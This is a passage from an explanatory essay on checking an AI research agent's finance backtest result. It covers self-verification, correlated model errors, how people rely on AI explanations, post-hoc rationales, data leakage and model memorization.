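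Hiding the original answer did not solve the problem. When the models answered the question afresh, they gave the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of the cases they had got wrong, close to the 80% in the calculation.

These were fairly small models working on images, so the 79% may not apply to an agent reviewing its own code. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to check solutions makes even small ones much better at judging their own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests models on checking difficult mathematics, GPT-5 was more reliable at criticising its own work than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *AQuA* (2026), which describes a system for trading research, warns that a reviewing agent may miss a bug because the code looks plausible. The system therefore uses separate software to control which data the agent can see and how it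 evaluates results.

Self-checking can be more useful when the question is narrower. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. A fresh session then described that detail without seeing either answer, and the description determined whether the original answer was kept. This method accepted wrong answers less often, by 14.6 percentage points, than the best method that only hid the original answer.

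An analyst could check the prepaid-expenses rule in a similar way. They could pick one trade in one company and ask a fresh session when the company published the accounts that the trade relied on, rather than asking whether the whole backtest is correct. They could then look up the date themselves.

### Asking a different model

A second model is a more independent checker than the model that produced the finding, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, they would do so a third of the time by chance. The actual rate was substantially higher, and reached 97% for one closely related pair. It was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so the best available checker may be a less independent one.

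Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The 87% applies only to questions that both models get wrong. If the second model correctly answers half of the questions the first gets wrong, it repeats about 43% of the first model's errors (0.5 × 87%). In the calculation above, agreement would then lower the chance of error from 30% to about 16%, a much smaller improvement than an independent checker would give.

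Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compressed responses from 38 models in pairs, since two texts with more in common compress into less space together, and corrected for how often each character appeared. Pairs of models whose responses differed more by this measure tended to share fewer errors on ten separate sets of questions. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high for the least similar pairs as for the most similar.

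These studies mostly used questions with a few possible answers. A backtest can go wrong in many more ways, so two models that made unrelated mistakes would hardly ever both report 0.60% a month. If their figures match, either both are right or they made the same mistake, such as assuming that investors could see year-end accounts on the last day of the year. The firm can check for such shared mistakes directly.

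The firm can also measure how well its second model checks. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends that financial firms use human-reviewed examples to calibrate a model used as a judge. Here, the firm could insert known bugs into correct backtests and count how many the second model misses.

### Reading the reasoning or rebuilding the result

Many systems show the intermediate reasoning behind an answer. Reading that reasoning doesn't verify the answer, because the same system produced both. The reasoning shown may also not describe how the system reached the answer. Chen and Wang kept such text for auditing but did not treat it as a faithful record of the computation. In *Explaining Too Much?*, people who saw summaries of a model's reasoning trusted it more but did no better on their tasks. Full reasoning from one model made performance worse. The text can still be useful if it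 mentions an assumption that the user can check elsewhere.

A check is much more independent if a colleague rebuilds the result from raw data without first seeing the agent's code. They should also start from company filings, or at least a different database. Otherwise, they will repeat any errors in the agent's data.

Even competent analysts often get different results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which 164 finance research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same data, and their results varied about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. In the paper's own pilot study, AI agents disagreed much as the human teams had. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) cites similar variation among AI agents using New York Stock Exchange data.

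In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent AI runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. Changing the model or the role it was told to play shifted the results, even among analyses that a judge had approved. A user who asks a second AI to check a finding could therefore get the confirmation they want by choosing its model or role.

The calculation above assumed that a checker confirms 95% of correct findings. If legitimate differences in method reduce this to 70%, agreement from a colleague who repeats 5% of errors is still strong evidence, leaving a 3% chance that the finding is wrong. Disagreement becomes weaker evidence of an error, with the chance that the finding is wrong falling from 89% to 58%. The colleague and the firm should then compare the two analyses step by step to find where they differ.

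A successful rebuild verifies only that the agent's data and calculation are right. If the prepaid-expenses pattern arose by chance, a colleague who uses the same 240 months will still find it, with the same t-statistic of 3.0.

### Whether more reasoning improves trading decisions

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning can improve results in mathematics and coding. Trading is a harder test because returns are noisy, but some users may still be inclined to defer more to a system that has spent longer on a problem.

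Chen and Wang had three models rank 100 heavily traded US shares on 241 days in 2024. The models received numerical data, news, or news with identifying details removed. The trading rule was always to buy the ten highest-ranked shares and sell short the ten lowest, at a cost of 10 basis points per trade. Within each comparison, only the amount of reasoning changed.

Low reasoning showed no reliable gain over the minimum setting in any of the nine comparisons. The largest estimate was 6.2 basis points a day in favour of low reasoning, with a 95% interval from −7.2 to +19.6. A useful benefit is still possible, because Chen and Wang considered 0.25 basis points a day worthwhile and their tests could reliably detect only effects of about 6 or more.

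In repeated runs on a smaller set of dates, reasoning lowered returns in one case. With identifying details removed from the news, DeepSeek-Flash earned 9.0 basis points a day less with low reasoning than with none (interval for the difference −16.2 to −1.8). Returns did not consistently rise or fall with more reasoning across the model's four settings.

Two other experiments found no clear benefit from reasoning. *When Reasoning Fails* (2025) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning had no advantage over GPT-4o mini in ranking Indian shares after costs, but because these are different models, the comparison didn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Chen and Wang cite an experiment with a fund that tracks the S&P 500, in which asking a model to reason step by step improved neither its trading nor the match between its confidence and its results.

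Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, found that more reasoning both helped and hurt agents in a simulated market that moved in real time. It helped them choose which offers to accept and carry out some trades, but it took time, so they tried to accept offers that had expired and got stuck with shares they needed to sell. Whether the benefits outweighed the delays depended on how fast the market moved.

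A research agent looking for patterns in 20 years of accounts has no such time pressure, so extra reasoning may help it more. But these experiments tested trading decisions, not backtest checking, and Chen and Wang's results came from three lightweight models in a single year. The experiments give the firm no reason to defer more to the prepaid-expenses finding just because the agent used a higher reasoning setting.

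### When deference is the better choice

Sometimes checking a finding costs more than it could save. Suppose an audit firm plans to send ten queries, each costing $500 in staff time, because of the prepaid-expenses finding. If the finding has a 30% chance of being wrong, even a perfect check would save only 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500 on average, so the firm shouldn't spend $4,000 rebuilding the analysis to check it.

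For an investment firm that would lose $400,000 on a false pattern, a checker that catches 95% of wrong findings saves $114,000 on average. It also rejects 5% of correct findings, which costs $14,000 on average if each would have earned $400,000. After paying $4,000 for the rebuild, the firm is still $96,000 better off.

On the same figures, even a checker that repeats 80% of errors is worth about $10,000, before its own cost, if the firm drops every finding the checker rejects. That benefit can disappear if the firm invests more because the checker confirmed a finding.

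Deference can also be the better choice when the user is worse at checking than the system. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) gave people advice from an AI model and asked them to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first two experiments, some participants always saw a second opinion too. They followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and in the first experiment they took longer.

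In a third experiment, people could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Film reviews are much easier to judge than backtests, but an analyst can make the same mistake of rejecting a correct result because someone has raised a doubt. An analyst who can't read code is unlikely to improve the agent's calculation by overruling it, though they may have better information than the agent about what the shares cost to trade.

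Lange warns that experts who always defer may lose the skill to notice when a system is wrong. A firm that usually defers could reduce this risk by having its staff rebuild a few findings chosen at random, say one in twenty. The results would also add to the agent's record.

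## Whether a plausible explanation justifies more reliance

A research agent often gives a reason for what it finds. Suppose the agent attributes its finding to managers who hide this year's costs in prepaid expenses, one of the explanations that fit the backtest. If the firm's analysts find this convincing, they need to decide whether the explanation justifies relying on the finding more than the backtest alone does.

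### How a good story could be evidence

The argument for more reliance is that a real pattern has a cause, which someone who understands accounting and markets can often work out. A pattern that arose by luck has no such cause, so a plausible explanation for it should be harder to find. Patterns with plausible explanations should therefore be real more often than patterns without them.

In Bayesian terms, the explanation has its own Bayes factor:

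probability of finding a plausible story if the pattern is real / probability of finding one if it is luck.

If a single attempt at an explanation produces a plausible story for 40% of real patterns and 10% of patterns that arose by chance, a plausible story multiplies the odds that a pattern is real by a Bayes factor of 4. An analyst who gave the prepaid-expenses pattern a 1% chance of being real before the backtest, and at most 19% after it on the stricter calculation, could then raise that to at most 48%.

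But few people stop after one attempt. If the attempts are independent and the writer keeps going until one works, the Bayes factor after n attempts is

[1 − (1 − 0.4)^n] / [1 − (1 − 0.1)^n].

| Attempts | Real patterns with a story | Lucky patterns with a story | Bayes factor | Probability that the pattern is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 48% |
| 5 | 92% | 41% | 2.3 | 35% |
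| 20 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 1.1 | 21% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 1.0 | 19% |

A language model can make 50 attempts at an explanation in a few minutes. Once it can explain any pattern, real or not, finding an explanation has a Bayes factor of 1, and the probability that the pattern is real is back to 19%. Failing to find an explanation after 20 attempts would be more informative, because that would almost never happen with a real pattern, but it would also be rare.

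Imagining the opposite result is a useful test here too. If fast growers had outperformed, the agent could have written that managers prepay insurance and rent when they expect strong demand and have spare cash, and that investors are slow to notice. If analysts would have found that explanation equally convincing, they have learned nothing from the first one about the direction of the effect.

### Why many investors still ask for a rationale

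The economist John Cochrane wrote in a finance textbook that the best hope of finding patterns that survive out of sample is to understand "the fundamental macroeconomic sources of risk". If some shares earn more because they do badly in recessions, investors who learn this will still want the extra return for holding them, so the pattern should last. A pattern that exists because investors have misjudged the shares may disappear once they correct the mistake.

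According to Chen and colleagues, theory helps if luck accounts for less of the original-sample return, on average, in patterns with theoretical support than in patterns with the same return but no such support.

The number of candidates that a theory excludes, like the length of a search, doesn't directly affect the share of findings that are real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argue that theory justifies a lower hurdle for patterns derived from it because it limits how many patterns a researcher can try. Trying fewer patterns reduces the chance of a lucky result somewhere in the search, but it makes each surviving pattern more credible only if the theory tends to pick real ones.

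In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2019) begin their checklist for investment research by asking whether a strategy has a sound economic foundation and whether that foundation existed before the research began. The agent's explanation about prepaid expenses might meet the first test, but it fails the second because the agent wrote it after the backtest.

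Huang and Fan require their agent to give an economic rationale for its formulas. They argue that this, together with the agent's memory of earlier results, bases its findings on lasting features of the market and not on "spurious data mining". The agent proposes each formula before testing it, which is better than explaining it afterwards. But it learns from each round of tests, so its later rationales can draw on what has already worked in the same data.

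The portfolio's good returns don't show whether requiring a rationale helped, because the system also uses fixed thresholds and data held back from the search. To measure the effect of the requirement, someone would have to run the same search with and without it and compare later returns.

### Whether theory improved later returns

Chen and colleagues used published research to test whether theory helps identify stable patterns. Peer review of a finance paper takes about five years on average, and reviewers examine the theory as well as the statistics. If theory helps, published predictors should hold up better than those found by a mechanical search.

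The published group began as 212 predictors from academic journals. Chen and colleagues removed those whose original results they could barely reproduce, those with too little later data, and extra versions from the same paper, which left 173. For each one, they searched 29,000 accounting ratios over the same years as the original study and kept every ratio with a t-statistic above 2.0 or below -2.0, about 6,000 per predictor. They then scaled all the strategies to the same return in the original sample and compared their returns in later years.

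The published and mined predictors both kept about half their original return. In an earlier version of the paper, the published predictors kept 53% and the mined ones 51%. Varma, in *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, a trader's commentary on the December 2025 revision, gives 56% for the published predictors and 50% to 51% for the mined ones. For a pattern that earned 0.60% a month in its original sample, a gap of six percentage points in the share kept amounts to about 0.04 percentage points of return a month.

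The comparison would be unfair if the mined ratios had stronger statistics to begin with. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated it using only ratios whose t-statistic was within 10% of the published predictor's and whose return was within 30%. They also tried excluding ratios whose returns moved closely with the published strategy's. The results barely changed.

Even famous predictors did not consistently outperform similar ones found by data mining. Trading on the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, which Eugene Fama and Kenneth French made prominent in 1992, earned 0.61% a month after the original sample period, compared with 0.65% for similar data-mined ratios. Momentum did better than its data-mined counterparts, earning 0.72% a month against their 0.52%.

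#### Which kinds of theory did worst

Two of the researchers read each paper and classified its explanation as risk (investors earn more for bearing it), mispricing (investors make mistakes), or neither. The last column below comes from one of the researchers' regressions.

| Explanation in the original paper | Predictors | Return remaining after the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 34 | 34% |
| Mispricing | 105 | 54% |
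| Neither, or undecided | 34 | 67% |

By Cochrane's reasoning, the risk group should have done best. That group has only 34 predictors, so the gap between it and the others is uncertain. The evidence that risk-based predictors lost some of their return is much stronger, and Chen and colleagues reject at the 0.1% level the hypothesis that they kept all of it.

More rigorous theory didn't help either. Only 24 of the 173 predictors had the support of a mathematical model, and the more demanding the model, the less return remained on average. One of the most elaborate models, published in 2010 and calibrated to match many features of the US economy, explained why companies that own a lot of real estate are riskier and should earn more. The strategy based on it earned 0.08% a month from the end of the original data in 2005 until 2023. There were only six models of this most demanding kind, so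 the trend is weak evidence that rigour hurts and no evidence that it helps.

The undecided papers may have beaten the mined accounting ratios because of the data they used. Many of them studied past share returns, which the mined ratios leave out, and several patterns in past returns have done well. This is a simpler explanation of the papers' success than the one Varma draws from it, that less theory is better.

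The choice of data made a large difference elsewhere too. Chen and colleagues repeated Harvey's ticker-letter search with 3,160 portfolios, and the strategies that passed the same threshold earned roughly nothing afterwards. So a rough judgement that company accounts might matter to investors, and that ticker letters probably don't, helped a great deal in finding strategies that kept earning returns, while the detailed theories that researchers added to particular accounting patterns helped little or not at all.

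#### How far the result applies

The published predictors date from 1973 to 2016, and Chen and colleagues warn that research practices change. They studied strategies that each use a single predictor, so the results may not apply to a portfolio that combines many. They also can't say why theory failed to help.

A firm investing today should also not expect to keep half of a pattern's return. Chen and colleagues identified the strongest accounting items in data from 1963 to 1980. The returns on those items did not fall on average from 1981 to 2004, but have since been only about 40% of their original level. The return on inventory growth, which is closely related to growth in prepaid expenses, has dropped to about 22% of its original level. If many of the firm's 240 months fall before 2005, the average of 0.60% may be a poor guide to what the rule would earn now.

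The study also tests theories as journals published them, and some were probably written to fit the results. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, note that reviewers and editors often ask for an "economic story" when a paper reports something new in the data. A theory written before the results might do better. Chen and colleagues argue that the order doesn't matter, as long as the theory helps researchers find stable patterns. They point out that physicists developed quantum mechanics to fit puzzling measurements. They are right in principle, but a reader who sees only the finished explanation can't tell whether it would help find stable patterns or merely fits the results already known. Checking a prediction made in advance is one way to find out.

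Even a correct explanation can be a reason to expect a pattern to fade. If managers do hide costs in prepaid expenses and investors miss it, the pattern depends on a mistake that investors can learn to avoid. The firm could accept the agent's explanation and still doubt that the rule will make money for long.

### Explanations that language models write to order

Novy-Marx and Velikov showed how easy it has become to produce explanations. They began with the same kind of accounting ratios and found 17,074 with enough data to test. In the simplest test, 7,102 of these predicted returns. Only 183 still did after stricter tests and an adjustment for six known factors, and 96 of those passed a final comparison with published predictors.

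One language model then gave each ratio an academic-sounding name, and another wrote three complete papers about each ratio, for a total of 288. The second model was instructed to include a section of about 300 words proposing economic mechanisms for the result and citing earlier research. The three papers on each ratio reported the same returns but explained them differently. Some of the papers they cited don't exist.

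Penn State's news article *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* calls the AI-generated papers "nearly indistinguishable" from papers by people. The university is describing its own researcher's work, but readers can't count on clumsy writing to help them spot an invented rationale.

In a later version, Novy-Marx and Velikov had the model write four papers for each ratio. Three followed assigned theories and the fourth was free to choose. An agent could apply the same theories to prepaid expenses:

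- *Slow diffusion of information:* investors look at profits first and take months to notice costs building up elsewhere in the accounts.
- *Production-based pricing:* companies spend more in advance when investors require a low return from them, so heavy spending precedes low returns.
- *Consumption-based pricing:* companies that have already paid their rent and insurance are safer in a recession, so investors accept a lower return.

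All three explanations fit the backtest, but they lead to different forecasts. If the first is right, the pattern should shrink as investors learn to read the accounts. If either of the others is right, it could last for decades. A user who asks for an explanation and happens to get the third may conclude that the pattern will persist, even though a different instruction would have produced the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

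Novy-Marx and Velikov describe their work partly as a warning that AI can "industrialize" the practice of forming hypotheses after the results are known. The Bayes factor of an explanation depends on how convincingly a model can explain lucky patterns compared with real ones. Their work doesn't show that a model can explain both equally well, because all of the ratios in it had passed strict tests.

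A firm could make the comparison for its own agent by collecting 40 little-known patterns that held up in later data and 40 that the agent found in shuffled data, where only luck could produce them. The agent would explain all 80 without being told which were which, and an accountant who also didn't know would mark each explanation as plausible or not. If the accountant marked 36 of the first group and 32 of the second as plausible, the Bayes factor would be 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1. A plausible explanation from this agent would then raise the probability that a pattern is real from 19% to only 21%.

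### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Experiments suggest that explanations mostly make users agree with an AI more, rather than helping them spot its errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied on the model's answers more when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

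Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and so did inconsistency within the explanation. Neither gives the firm much protection. An agent's rationale can be consistent and still false, and the invented references in the machine-written finance papers would help only a reader who looked them up.

Two studies support the same conclusion. In *Explaining Too Much?*, summaries of a model's reasoning raised trust without improving performance. In an older study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

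The exceptions are cases where an explanation makes the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when a maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. For example, anyone can see whether a highlighted path through a maze hits a wall.

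The analysts can't tell from an economic rationale whether the pattern is luck, because the agent's account of managers and hidden costs would read the same either way. A note that the backtest uses each company's accounts six months after its year-end is duller, but they can check it against a filing date.

Asking for the opposing case may help more than asking for a longer explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people checking factual claims relied too much on a model's explanations when these were wrong. Showing them explanations of why a claim was true and why it was false reduced this overreliance. It did not make them significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine, so the technique does not replace outside evidence. The firm could ask the agent to make the best case that its prepaid-expenses pattern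 only reflects companies expanding, and have the analysts read that alongside the original explanation.

### Turning the story into a prediction

An explanation justifies more reliance if it also predicts something new, as Harvey asks. Novy-Marx and Velikov give the example of Newton, who is said to have thought of gravity after seeing an apple fall, but whose theory also explained the motion of the planets and the tides.

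For prepaid expenses, that prediction was a later fall in profits, and the firm can work out how large the fall should be. Suppose the company whose prepaid expenses rose by $5 million should have recorded that amount as a cost this year, and its underlying business doesn't change. Its reported pre-tax profit this year is then $5 million too high.

Next year, the company has to deduct that $5 million. If it hides nothing more, next year's profit is $5 million too low, and reported profit falls by $10 million from this year to next. If it hides another $5 million, the two amounts cancel out and next year's profit is correct, so reported profit falls by $5 million. Each dollar of hidden cost should therefore make next year's reported profit one to two dollars lower than this year's.

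Most growth in prepaid expenses probably doesn't come from hidden costs, so the average effect would be smaller. If a tenth of the growth came from hidden costs, profits would fall by 10 to 20 cents for each dollar of growth. If the growth came only from expansion, profits should fall no more than at companies with similar profits and similar growth in sales and assets.

Cash flow gives a second way to tell the explanations apart. The company has already paid the $5 million, so deducting it next year lowers profit but not cash flow. If profits fell because business was getting worse, cash flow would normally fall too. So if the agent's explanation is right, the firm should see profit fall in company accounts without a matching fall in cash flow.

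This test would support the claim about managers, but investors might have seen through the accounting all along, so the firm also needs a prediction about prices. If investors are surprised when the costs appear, much of the underperformance should come around the days when companies announce their profits. Four announcements a year, with a three-day window around each, cover 12 of about 252 trading days, or 5%. The rule earned about 7.2% a year, so if that return were spread evenly, about 0.35 percentage points would fall in the announcement windows. If the agent's account is right, the figure should be much higher. This second test is weaker evidence than the same test on new data because it uses returns from the same 240 months.

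Suppose the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that both predictions hold if the pattern is real, since it could be real for some other reason, and a 5% chance if the pattern is luck. If both hold, the Bayes factor is 10, and the probability that the pattern is real rises from 19% to 70%. If either fails, it falls to 11%. The original story could only have raised the probability, because the agent would have kept writing until it had a story.

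The firm must write down both predictions, including the size of effect it would count as success, before anyone, including the agent, looks at the results. The agent already has the accounts in its database and may have seen how profits changed. If the agent tests ten predictions and reports only the two that worked, the firm has no more reason to rely on the pattern than it had with the explanation alone.

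If profits don't fall as predicted, the firm should drop the idea that hidden costs drive the pattern. The agent will probably offer another explanation, and the firm should give that explanation no weight until it yields a prediction of its own.

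## Checking the data and the calculation

Before the firm tests any explanation of the prepaid-expenses pattern, it needs to know that the pattern is in the data. If the code divides by the wrong number or matches returns to the wrong month, it can show 0.60% a month when there is no pattern. An analyst can find many such errors by opening the tables behind the result, but people who check AI's work often start elsewhere.

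### How people check analyses that AI has written

Gu and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check AI-written analyses. The researchers took the analyses from real OpenAI Code Interpreter output and mostly chose ones with errors. Of the 52 checking sequences they recorded, 39 involved an error. All the participants had first done a practice task that contained an error, so they knew to look for mistakes.

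In 41 of the 52 sequences, people began by reading the AI's explanation or its code. They often turned to the data only when something looked wrong. On 31 occasions someone had noticed a possible problem but not yet settled it, and on 17 of these they went on to examine mainly the data. Nobody noticed a problem in 18 sequences, but only 13 of the 52 involved a correct answer, so people saw nothing wrong in at least 5 of the 39 with errors.

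One participant worked on the earlier example of November returns, in which the AI had counted units instead of distinct products. The participant looked through the original data, then used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. This expected answer contained the same mistake, so it was bound to match the AI's, and the participant accepted the result because of the match.

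Other participants formed expectations without the AI's help. One worked out roughly how many rows a merged table should have and saw that the count was off. Another thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed too many and went back to the code. People also noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions, such as how it had interpreted a column labelled "2021". The tasks involved filtering, counting and merging, which are simpler than a backtest.

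In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists analyzing their own tissue images with an agent powered by Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The biologists consulted images in 101 of the recorded moments and code in 31. All ten said an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see.

Even experts looking at the source can mistake an error for a real pattern. One biologist attributed unusually large cells to the tissue, but they appeared large because the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for outlining cells. An analyst could similarly attribute a jump in prepaid expenses to expansion when it came from a change in the database's definition. Hugie and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught.

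Checking seems to be lighter in everyday work. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a task they had done with AI. Of these researchers, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Some may have left out checks they did, but their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

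Users who see only an explanation miss mistakes even when they are looking for them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, told ten marketing and sales staff that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the three who did best. They caught none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones.

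In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people in one group noticed the error, compared with eight of nine in a second group, who saw the explanation as clearly separated steps. Separating the steps made little difference to whether people noticed subtler flaws, but asking an agent for numbered steps and a list of assumptions takes almost no effort.

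### Six checks on the prepaid-expenses result

The analyst should start by writing down what the code does, working from the code itself and not from the agent's summary. The description might read, "Each month, rank companies by the change in prepaid expenses divided by last year's sales, buy the lowest tenth and sell short the highest tenth." To write this, the analyst has to settle details that the summary may leave out, such as how the code handles missing balances. Suppose it treats them as zero. When a company with $500 million in sales starts to list its $15 million of prepaid expenses separately, the code records an increase equal to 3% of sales. That is enough to put the company among the fastest growers, even though its prepaid expenses haven't grown.

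Next, the analyst should predict a rough result before looking at the agent's figures. Suppose a company had sales of $500 million and prepaid expenses of $10 million last year. If its prepaid expenses grow by 8%, they rise by $0.8 million, or 0.16% of last year's sales. A typical value near 8% in the agent's table would suggest that the code divided by last year's prepaid expenses instead of by sales. Given the record of similar ratios, a return of 0.60% a month is believable, but 6% would almost certainly be a mistake.

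Tracing a few companies by hand means finding their original filings, calculating the ratio, and following each company through to a trade and a return. A random sample of ten companies has an 89% chance of including at least one affected by an error if the error affects 20% of companies, but only an 18% chance if it affects 2%. The analyst can improve the odds by choosing companies with the most extreme ratios, because data errors often produce extreme values and the rule trades only the extremes. Including a company that merged and one that failed also helps.

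Row counts can reveal errors that affect too few companies to show up in a small sample. Suppose an analyst's code merges a table of accounts with a table of share prices by matching company and date. With 3,000 companies and 240 months, the price table has 720,000 rows, and adding the accounts should not change that. If the merged table has 756,000 rows, some company-months appear more than once, perhaps because the database holds both original and corrected accounts. If it has 600,000, the analyst needs to find out which companies disappeared. Duplicates and losses can cancel out, so it is safer to count distinct company-months as well.

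The analyst can then recalculate the headline figure another way, for example by sorting companies into ten groups by prepaid-expense growth and calculating each group's average return in a spreadsheet. If the slowest growers earned 1.10% a month and the fastest 0.50%, the difference matches the agent's 0.60%. A steady decline of about 0.07 points from each group to the next fits the claim about growth better than similar returns in the middle eight groups and different returns only at the two ends.

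The last check is whether the result depends on a few months or companies. Removing the best months always lowers the average, so the analyst needs a benchmark for how much it should fall. The 240 monthly returns add up to 144 percentage points. If they follow a bell curve, the best five contribute about 40 of those points, and the other 235 months average about 0.44%. If the best five contributed 90 points, the rest would average only 0.23%, and the finding would mostly reflect what happened in those five months.

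A single company can also affect the result, often because its recorded prices are wrong. Suppose a company replaces every ten shares with one, so the share price rises tenfold, and the database fails to adjust for it. The database then shows a 900% return in a month when the company's owners gained nothing. If the rule buys equal amounts of 300 companies' shares, this error adds 3 percentage points to that month's return and 0.0125 points to the 20-year monthly average. Ten such errors would account for about a fifth of the 0.60%.

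### Information from the future

*Leakage* occurs when an analysis of the past uses information that was not available at the time. According to Nikolopoulos, crude uses of future data are rare in well-developed research, but subtler forms are very common.

The simplest form of look-ahead bias comes from dating accounts too early. Suppose a company's year ends on 31 December and it publishes its accounts on 10 March. If the code treats the accounts as known on 31 December, the backtest can short the shares in January, before the poor results are published and the price falls. The analyst can compare trade dates with filing dates, then rerun the backtest with the accounts delayed by another three months. A pattern that unfolds over a year should lose only part of its return. If the return drops from 0.60% to 0.10%, most of it probably came from using the accounts before they were published.

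Restatements cause a similar problem even when the dates are right. Suppose a company first reports that prepaid expenses rose from $10 million to $11 million, an increase equal to 0.2% of sales. A year later, after an investigation, it corrects the second figure to $15 million, and the database overwrites the original. The increase is now 1% of sales, so the backtest sells the shares short before the investigation that made them fall. The firm needs the figures as companies first reported them, which some databases keep.

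If the database leaves out companies that failed, the effect on the measured return depends on whether the portfolio would have bought their shares or sold them short. Suppose 2% of slow growers and 1% of fast growers fail each year, and their shares lose 90%. Leaving them out raises the yearly return on the slow growers, which the portfolio buys, by about 1.8 percentage points, and on the fast growers, which it sells short, by about 0.9. This overstates the portfolio's return by about 0.9 points a year, so its true monthly return is about 0.53%, not 0.60%. If fast growers had failed more often than slow growers, the omission would have made the return look smaller than it was.

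Virk and Liu's results suggest that readers will often miss this problem, because everything in the agent's report is correct and the failed companies are just missing from it. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites research in which much of the excess return from strategies based on language models disappeared after corrections for missing companies and for the use of future information.

Scaling by whole-period averages is harder to spot. Suppose the agent divides each company's prepaid-expense growth by its own 20-year average. One company's prepaid expenses grew by 1% of sales in each of the first four years and then stopped growing, so its 20-year average is 0.2%. In year four, its growth looks five times normal, although it was ordinary by the company's record up to then. The score is high because the company was about to stop expanding, which nobody knew at the time. The code should use only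 the average to date, or compare companies with one another in the same month.

Overlapping outcome windows matter if the agent fits a model to predict returns over a year. The outcome for an observation from the end of December 2015 runs from January to December 2016, and the outcome for one from the end of January 2016 runs from February 2016 to January 2017. If the agent trains the model on the first and tests it on the second, the two outcomes share 11 months, so the test isn't really on new data. The agent should drop every training observation whose outcome extends into the test period. The prepaid-expenses rule doesn't have this problem as long as it uses one-month returns.

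The analyst can also check for leakage by running the agent's whole procedure on data with no real pattern, where it should find nothing.

### When the model remembers what happened

A language model can bring in future information even if every figure has the right date, because its training text may describe what happened next. This doesn't affect ordinary code that calculates a ratio, but it can matter if the agent also has a language model read each annual report and judge whether the rise in prepaid expenses looks suspicious. If the training text covers a company's later collapse, the model may rate the company's earlier accounts as more suspicious than an analyst at the time would have.

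In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened afterwards. Knowing the outcome usually wouldn't change a balance copied from a filing, but it would change a judgment about risk, tone or importance.

Memory of its training data could also influence which ratio the agent proposes. Training on decades of accruals research gives a model some information about what worked, including in months whose data the agent held back and never opened, so the held-back data may not be entirely new to it.

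Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for economic figures, giving it only their names and dates. The unemployment rates it gave were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. For monthly changes in US employment outside farming, the average error was 0.00% over the ten years before the cutoff and 97.4% afterwards. GPT-4o also recalled some individual share prices, especially those of prominent companies. Current models may recall more or less than GPT-4o.

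#### Telling the model to forget, or hiding the names

Telling a model to ignore information after a certain date doesn't reliably stop it from using that information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its real training cutoff. After the real cutoff it was right 40% of the time, though that covers only about five quarters. Even a low score under such an instruction would be weak evidence that the model had ignored the later information, since it might have memorized the answers and be imitating a less accurate forecaster.

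Hiding names is more promising but unreliable. The same researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from chief executives' opening remarks on investor calls. GPT-4o still recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the company, quarter and year of a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen from general comments about production delays and a large order.

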